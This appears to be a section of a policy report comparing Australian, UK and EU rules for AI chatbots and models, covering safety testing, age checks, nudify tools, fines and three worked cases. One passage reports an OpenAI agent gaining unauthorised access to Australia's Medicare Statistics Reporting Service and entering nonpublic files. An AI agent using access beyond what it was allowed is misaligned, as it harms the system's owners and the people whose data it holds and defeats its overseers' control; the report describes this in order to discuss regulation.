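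In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add tests for emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. By OpenAI's own measure, an updated version of GPT-5 responded as intended in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version.

The timing does not show what caused this change, because OpenAI was under pressure from several directions:

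- **August 2025:** The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sue OpenAI in California.
- **9 September 2025:** eSafety registers the code covering chatbots.
- **11 September 2025:** The US Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots.
- **October 2025:** California passes a law on companion chatbots that requires procedures for dealing with suicidal users.

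Australia's code covers self-harm material but not emotional reliance, so a company would not need the new test for emotional reliance to comply with it. The lawsuit, the American inquiry and OpenAI's own work with mental health experts are more likely to have led to the test. Australian law could become a stronger reason for such tests once the duty of care starts, because of the amendment on children's dependence on chatbots.

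Australia's rules may matter more to smaller companies. Companies like Nomi and Chub AI have the most to improve because they red-teamed only some of their models. But Australia is a small market, and they can leave it more easily than they can build a testing team.

eSafety could provide better evidence. Since 22 December 2025 it has been able to demand yearly compliance reports from high-impact AI services, with supporting evidence that their measures are appropriate. The standard does not require anyone to publish these reports. A summary of how often companies tested, what they found and what they changed would show much more than their public statements do.

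### Who tests for dangerous capabilities?

The standard covers a few dangerous answers, such as instructions for a terrorist act, which count as pro-terror material. The provider of a high-impact chatbot must therefore test whether it will give such instructions. But this testing does not measure how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it could break into a computer network by itself. The rules also don't set tests for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

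In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, part of Australia's public health insurance system, as White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The agent entered both public and nonpublic files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). A test for child abuse or terrorist material would not have revealed that the agent might do this.

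| Risk | Responsible body | Do the online safety rules require tests now? |
|---|---|---|
| Child exploitation and pro-terror outputs | eSafety | Yes, for high-impact AI services |
| Pornography, self-harm and violence reaching children | eSafety | Yes, for moderate-risk services that block the material |
| Children's emotional dependence | eSafety, once the duty of care starts | No |
| Biological and cyber misuse, loss of control | AI Safety Institute for research and advice; a proposed regulator for enforcement | No |

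The government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026. Its job is to study and test advanced AI and to advise ministers and existing regulators, not to enforce rules.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a proposed AI safety regulator on 10 November 2026 in response to the Medicare incident. Companies would have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). White adds that they would need security controls during development and deployment, and would have to keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

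The rules would apply to all "frontier AI companies" that want to operate in Australia, as Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports. The government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. It has not set a date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

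Later in November, a rapid review made 18 recommendations. EconoTimes reports that they include a duty to report misaligned AI behaviour and possible changes to the criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

The proposal would place some testing duties on the developer, which the online safety standard mostly does not. It would also require evaluation by someone outside the company, although for different risks from those eSafety regulates. It would probably not cover a nudify app built on an older model, while a leading general assistant could be subject to both regulators. A single update to that assistant might then need one assessment for harm to children and another for hacking, so it would help if the regulators could accept some of the same evidence.

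## How do the United Kingdom and the European Union treat the same services?

UK law covers some chatbots but not others, depending on whether they search the web, let users share material or can make pornographic images. The government plans to close much of that gap in 2027. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act regulates online services such as social networks and search engines, and the AI Act also puts duties on companies that develop AI models.

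### Which chatbots does the UK cover?

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the UK Online Safety Act. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act applies to three kinds of service:

- user-to-user services, where people can share material with each other
- search services, which search more than one website or database
- services that publish pornographic images, video or audio

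A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act, but in Australia it would fall into the residual category of designated internet services. The UK test also depends on what a product can do, not on its main purpose. A general assistant that looks things up on the web can therefore be a search service in the UK, although it is usually not a search engine in Australia.

Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces. The main duties apply only to search results and to material that users share with each other, as Ofcom (2026) explained in February. For example, if a chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to skip meals, the provider has duties about the advice if the chatbot found it on a website, because it is then search content, but generally has none if the model composed it from its training.

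The UK's separate pornography rule requires "highly effective" age checks. It does not cover text, so a chatbot that only writes explicit stories can operate without age checks in the UK, but it needs them in Australia if it is high-risk.

The gap affects fewer children than this might suggest, because the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most, according to the UK government's *Growing up in the online world* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026). Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children were more likely to use AI chatbots than adults, two-thirds of whom used them. The Act is more likely to leave out small companion apps and image generators, which include some of the riskiest products.

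### What has Ofcom investigated?

The gap became clear when people used Grok to make sexualised deepfakes. Ofcom contacted X about the images on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading on its network, and whether it removed them quickly.

Ofcom could do this because X is a social network. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which belongs to a separate company, xAI. It could consider only whether xAI was publishing pornography without proper age checks. Whether the Act's main duties covered an image could therefore depend on whether the user had requested it on X or in the standalone service.

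Privacy law did not have this problem, and on 3 February the UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into how both companies developed and used Grok.

Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the case in October, after nine months, which is a long time given that the product's owner can change it in a day. A final decision is unconfirmed.

Ofcom has also investigated whether Novi, which runs a companion chatbot service, used strong enough age checks to keep children away from pornography. The service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. As in Australia's codes, the test does not cover a child's attachment to the chatbot.

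Ofcom, like eSafety, has trouble enforcing its decisions abroad. It can ask a court to cut a website off from its business partners or block it in the UK, but only while the website is breaking the rules. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, said a service could block UK users to comply with the law and then easily return. Ofcom also cannot get a blocking order just because a company hasn't paid a fine. Griffiths suggested allowing orders in both situations, which would help most against nudify sites that change owners or addresses.

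### How is the UK closing the gap?

The scandal led the government to seek powers over chatbots such as Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT, according to a Financial Times report quoted by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. Parliament granted those powers in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law at the end of April.

Section 248 lets the minister amend the UK Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated material. It defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate such content, "no matter what proportion" of its content comes from AI. The minister could require these services to assess and reduce their risks and to report child abuse material, and could let Ofcom fine them.

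The minister has not yet used this power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation on how to use it, open from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027. The consultation covers chatbots, AI agents, and image, video and audio generators. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. Until they take effect, a standalone chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share its replies can remain outside the Act.

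Changing an Act by regulation is faster than passing a new one, which suits a technology that changes quickly. But Parliament can usually only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. Australia made a different choice in November, when it dropped a proposal to let its minister add new harms to the duty of care.

Section 248 covers only illegal content and AI services that people use to commit serious crimes, so it does not allow rules about, for example, a lawful but unhealthy friendship with a chatbot. The government can make such rules under a second power, in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. The law firm Stephenson Harwood expects ministers to use the two powers together, according to its summary *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

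### New crimes for people who supply harmful tools

The Crime and Policing Act also targets people who make or distribute tools, whether or not they run an online service:

| Measure | What it covers | Maximum prison term | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child abuse images | 5 years | Not in the August 2026 text of the Act |
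| Nudify tools | Making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images | 3 years | Since 29 June 2026 |
| Removal of intimate images | Social networks and search engines must have systems to remove reported images within 48 hours | None for missing the deadline; ignoring a later order from Ofcom can be a crime | Since 29 June 2026 |

A court decides whether something is a nudify tool by asking what a reasonable person would think it was for, so calling it a "photo editor" does not exempt it. The supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to stop people from making intimate images without consent. This gives the developer of a general image model a strong reason to test its filters and keep the results.

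Unlike Australia's online safety rules, the child abuse offence will apply to someone who runs a specially adapted model offline at home, because possessing the model will itself be a crime. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* protects internet services that store such a model without knowing what it is, provided they remove it promptly once they find out. This protects a model repository that responds to reports, but gives it little reason to look for abusive models itself.

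Criminal law works less well against foreign operators. British citizens and companies can be liable for these offences even when they act abroad, but an Argentine company that runs a nudify site from Buenos Aires is much harder to prosecute.

### Legal permission to test

In the UK, as in Australia, a tester may commit a crime if a safety test makes a model produce a child abuse image. According to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament on the government's proposed solution, developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail.

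In November 2025 the government proposed a defence for authorised testers. It covers child abuse material, intimate images made without consent and extreme pornography, according to Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The route has three steps:

1. The minister makes regulations that allow certain people to test models and set the conditions.
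2. An authorised person tries to make a model produce the illegal material.
3. If the model does, the tester has a defence to the relevant offences, as long as the test stayed within the conditions.

An earlier version of the bill would have authorised tests only to investigate tools for making child abuse images. The new version can cover an ordinary image model whose developer wants to know whether its filters work. Hanson, the minister in charge of the bill, told the House of Lords that the measures were vital for protecting the public from "some of the gravest harms" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

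It is unconfirmed whether ministers have made the regulations or authorised anyone. A developer without authorisation should assume the ordinary criminal law still applies.

The UK scheme allows people to test for this material but does not require them to. Australia requires high-impact services to test for it, but gives them no clear defence if they create it in the process. A scheme that both required testing and gave testers a clear defence would be better than either.

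### The UK's plans for children

On 15 June 2026 the UK government announced that it would ban social media for under-16s. It plans to copy Australia's model and exempt messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026). The government promised to put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026 and expects the ban to start in spring 2027.

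The plans go further than Australia's in several ways. Games and other services will have to stop under-16s from livestreaming and talking to strangers. By default, social networks will block 16- and 17-year-olds between midnight and 6am and turn off autoplay and personalised feeds for them, though these teenagers will be able to change the settings.

The government also plans new rules for chatbots:

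- Under-18s will not be able to use services that mainly offer sexualised chatbots.
- Other chatbots will not be able to offer children features for sexual roleplay.
- Chatbots will have to make under-18s take regular breaks. The government will consult experts on how long and how frequent these should be.
- If other safeguards fail, the government may ban children from certain chatbots that give harmful mental health advice.

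Chatbots for business or customer service will be exempt.

The minister said the UK would be the first country to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s. This somewhat overstates the UK's lead, because Australia's code already requires high-risk chatbots to check users' ages before writing explicit text. However, the British rule would apply to sexual roleplay on any chatbot outside the exemption and would not depend on the chatbot's risk tier.

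Compulsory breaks are a response to worries about dependence. In the government's consultation, 80% of those who answered the full version saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, though people chose whether to respond, so this does not measure public opinion. Breaks are easy to check because a regulator only has to time them. But they do not change what the chatbot says, and a child attached to a companion can come straight back when the break ends. Australia's amendment on emotional dependence addresses the problem more directly, but compliance will be much harder to check.

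The UK may also produce better evidence about social media bans. The Wellcome Trust, a health charity, will fund independent studies of how the ban affects the mental health of tens of thousands of teenagers, far more than the main Australian evaluation followed. The government's own pilot was much smaller, with about 300 teenagers. For four weeks, some tried a 15-minute daily limit, an overnight curfew or removing social media apps completely, while others were in a comparison group. Many reported better sleep and concentration, but some felt cut off from their friends.

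The EU's Digital Services Act contains no equivalent ban, and the European Parliament's call for a minimum age of 16 is not binding.

### How the EU came to treat ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT to this group as a "very large online search engine". It was the first generative AI service in the group, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users, as Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes.

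OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. They centre on "systemic risks", which Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) says the company must assess and reduce. Under the Act, these include:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
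- harm to elections and public debate
- harm to children, public health or people's physical and mental wellbeing

The company must do this assessment at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. It must also pay for an independent audit each year and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide yearly turnover.

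The third risk on the list, harm to elections and public debate, is one that Australia's duty of care seems to leave out.

The search engine label fits ChatGPT less well when it is not searching, such as when a user asks it to invent a bedtime story. It is unclear how far the duties apply to such conversations. The Commission could resolve this by looking at the whole product, but a court might insist on the narrower meaning of "search engine".

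Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms accessible to children must also give them a high level of privacy and safety. This duty covers services that spread users' material to the public, such as social networks, so it doesn't apply to a companion app whose conversations stay private. Small companies are mostly exempt. The Commission can still act against a chatbot built into a large platform, and it opened its own investigation of X over Grok on 26 January 2026.

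### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside them. These rules start at different times, and in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone some of them and add a ban on nudify systems. The dates below follow that agreement, and the exact wording is in the published amendment.

| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine for a large company |
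|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative AI and on exploiting people's age, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
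| Marking AI-generated output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on systems that create child abuse material or fake intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Most rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

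In each row, the higher of the two figures applies. For small companies, it is generally the lower one.

The nudification ban covers products made to create fake nudes and products that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. A general image generator with weak filters could therefore fall under the ban, while Australia's new power over nudify apps covers only those that people use mainly to make fake nudes.

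**General-purpose models** have two levels of duties. All developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, and most must document how their model works. Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
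- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model from theft and other security threats

The EU's voluntary code of practice on assessing AI risks singles out four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must consider other risks too, but the code does not single out child abuse imagery. A developer could therefore test a model thoroughly for the EU and still need a different set of tests for Australia.

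The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and require access to a model, which it can evaluate itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw it, whereas eSafety has no comparable power.

### Case 1: a companion chatbot and a 14-year-old

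Suppose a 14-year-old uses a small company's standalone companion app every night. The app often writes explicit text, but it does not make pictures, search the web or let users share their conversations.

| | Australia | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The app's provider | Nobody under the UK Online Safety Act yet; the provider under the planned rules | The app's provider; the developer is responsible for the underlying model |
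| What must they test? | The model, for child exploitation and pro-terror material; the age checks | Nothing yet | No set tests for the app |
| Must the app check age? | Yes, before it writes explicit text | Not yet; planned for sexual features | No general duty |
| Who enforces? | eSafety | Ofcom, under the planned rules | National authorities for the app |
| Maximum fine | A$54.6 million | None now; £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue once the UK Online Safety Act applies | €35 million or 7% for banned manipulation; the lower figure for a small company |

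Australian law currently protects this child the most. UK law doesn't require the provider to check users' ages now, but it would if the app added nude pictures.

The EU could use its ban on exploiting people's age, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot distorted the child's behaviour in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. This would be difficult if the child was also unhappy for other reasons. Regulators may be able to act more quickly under privacy law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million, partly because it had no effective way to check users' ages.

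### Case 2: a general assistant gets a new model

A large laboratory replaces the model in its assistant with one trained using more than 10²⁵ operations. The assistant searches the web, has more than 45 million users in the EU, and has a moderate risk of producing age-restricted material in Australia.

| | Australia | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The laboratory, as the assistant's provider | The laboratory, as the provider of a search service | The laboratory twice: as the model's developer and as the provider of a very large search engine |
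| What must it test? | The model, for child exploitation and pro-terror material, and for age-restricted material if it blocks this instead of checking ages | It must reassess the service's risks before a significant change; no set model tests | The model, for systemic risks; it must also assess the service's effects on society |
| Must it check age? | Either check age or block age-restricted material | Only if the assistant can make pornographic images | Not automatically, but it may need to as a way of reducing risk |
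| Who enforces? | eSafety | Ofcom | The European Commission |
| Maximum fine | A$54.6 million | £18 million or 10% | 3% or €15 million for the model; 6% for the service |

The EU examines this change most closely. Its rules for AI models could reveal that an assistant had become better at hacking, which neither Australia's nor the UK's online safety law is designed to do. Australia is more specific about child abuse material, while the EU mostly leaves the company to decide which risks matter and explain why.

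The laboratory has to prepare several overlapping assessments for one update. It can reuse some evidence, such as records of how often the model follows a harmful instruction, but a result that satisfies one regulator may not satisfy another. For example, a test of whether the model can help a chemist make a weapon doesn't measure how it responds to a lonely teenager.

### Case 3: an open-weight image model

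A developer uploads a small image model to a public repository. The model has no special purpose, but someone adapts it to make fake nudes and child abuse images and uploads that version too.

| | Australia | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The repository; the uploaders, through its terms; anyone who offers the model as a public service | Anyone who makes, adapts or supplies the nudify version; also anyone who possesses the child abuse version, once that offence starts | The original developer, if the model counts as general-purpose; anyone who turns either version into a product |
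| What must they test? | The repository has no duty to test each model | Nothing, but a developer's tests could support its defence | No systemic-risk tests unless the model poses such a risk |
| Must anyone check age? | Not for downloads | Not for downloads; yes for a website that uses it to publish pornography | No |
| Who enforces? | eSafety | Police and prosecutors; Ofcom for services the UK Online Safety Act covers | The Commission for general-purpose models; national authorities for products |
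| Maximum fine | A$54.6 million | A court can impose a fine, prison or both | €15 million or 3% for breaking model rules; €35 million or 7% for selling a banned system |

The EU regulates models, but its rules have a limited effect on small, open ones. A small model is unlikely to reach the systemic-risk threshold, and developers of genuinely open models do not have to produce most of the technical documentation. The nudification ban applies to AI systems, so it may not cover model weights alone until someone builds them into an app.

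The UK does the most to address the adapted version because it can prosecute the person who made it. Australia, however, can put pressure on the repository before police have identified that person.

### Which fines are large enough?

The maximum fines look very different for companies of different sizes. The table assumes that all of a company's worldwide revenue counts:

| Rule | Company with revenue of €10 billion | Company with revenue of €10 million |
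|---|---|---|
| Australia's present codes and standards | A$54.6 million | A$54.6 million |
| UK Online Safety Act | €1 billion | £18 million |
| EU Digital Services Act | €600 million | €600,000 |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | €700 million | €700,000 |

Australia's current maximum penalty is small for the biggest companies, though the duty of care will raise it to as much as 5% of global revenue. The EU caps penalties at a percentage of revenue, which protects start-ups from ruin but also keeps penalties low for the many nudify services run by small companies. The UK maximum is severe for both large and small companies, but Griffiths told the committee that recovering money from overseas sites with no UK assets can be "particularly challenging".

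### Should the law regulate the service or the model?

Australia and the UK mainly regulate services and the harmful material that people might find or make on them. The UK adds criminal offences for some tools. The EU also regulates services, but it puts separate duties on the model's developer, even if the developer never deals with the public.

One advantage of regulating services is that the provider knows the most about its users. It can tell when its app is popular with teenagers, set up age checks and respond to complaints. The rules also apply whatever the size of the model, which matters because a nudify app can do great harm with an old, cheap one.

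The drawbacks are duplicated testing and awkward boundaries, such as the one Australia draws between search engines and chatbots. The UK's boundary is worse for now, because a chatbot that falls outside it may have no online safety duties at all.

Regulating the model lets its developer fix a weakness once for every app that uses it. It also covers dangers that have little to do with the content of a single reply, such as an agent that breaks into computer systems. The EU can inspect the model instead of relying on the company's description, provided the Commission can hire enough people with the skills to do so.

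The main weakness of the EU's approach is that its threshold is based on computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to whether a model will make fake nudes or encourage a child to become dependent on it. The EU therefore relies on other laws for these harms, and those laws may not cover a small companion app. Supervision is also complicated, because the Commission oversees general-purpose models and very large services while national authorities handle most other products.

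The approaches are becoming more alike. The EU's nudification ban targets a specific kind of content, and the UK's next regulations should bring the coverage of UK law closer to Australia's. Australia's proposed regulator for frontier AI would give Australia some of the control the EU has over developers. Regulating both developers and providers makes sense if developers test the model for weaknesses and providers test how the finished product responds to users.
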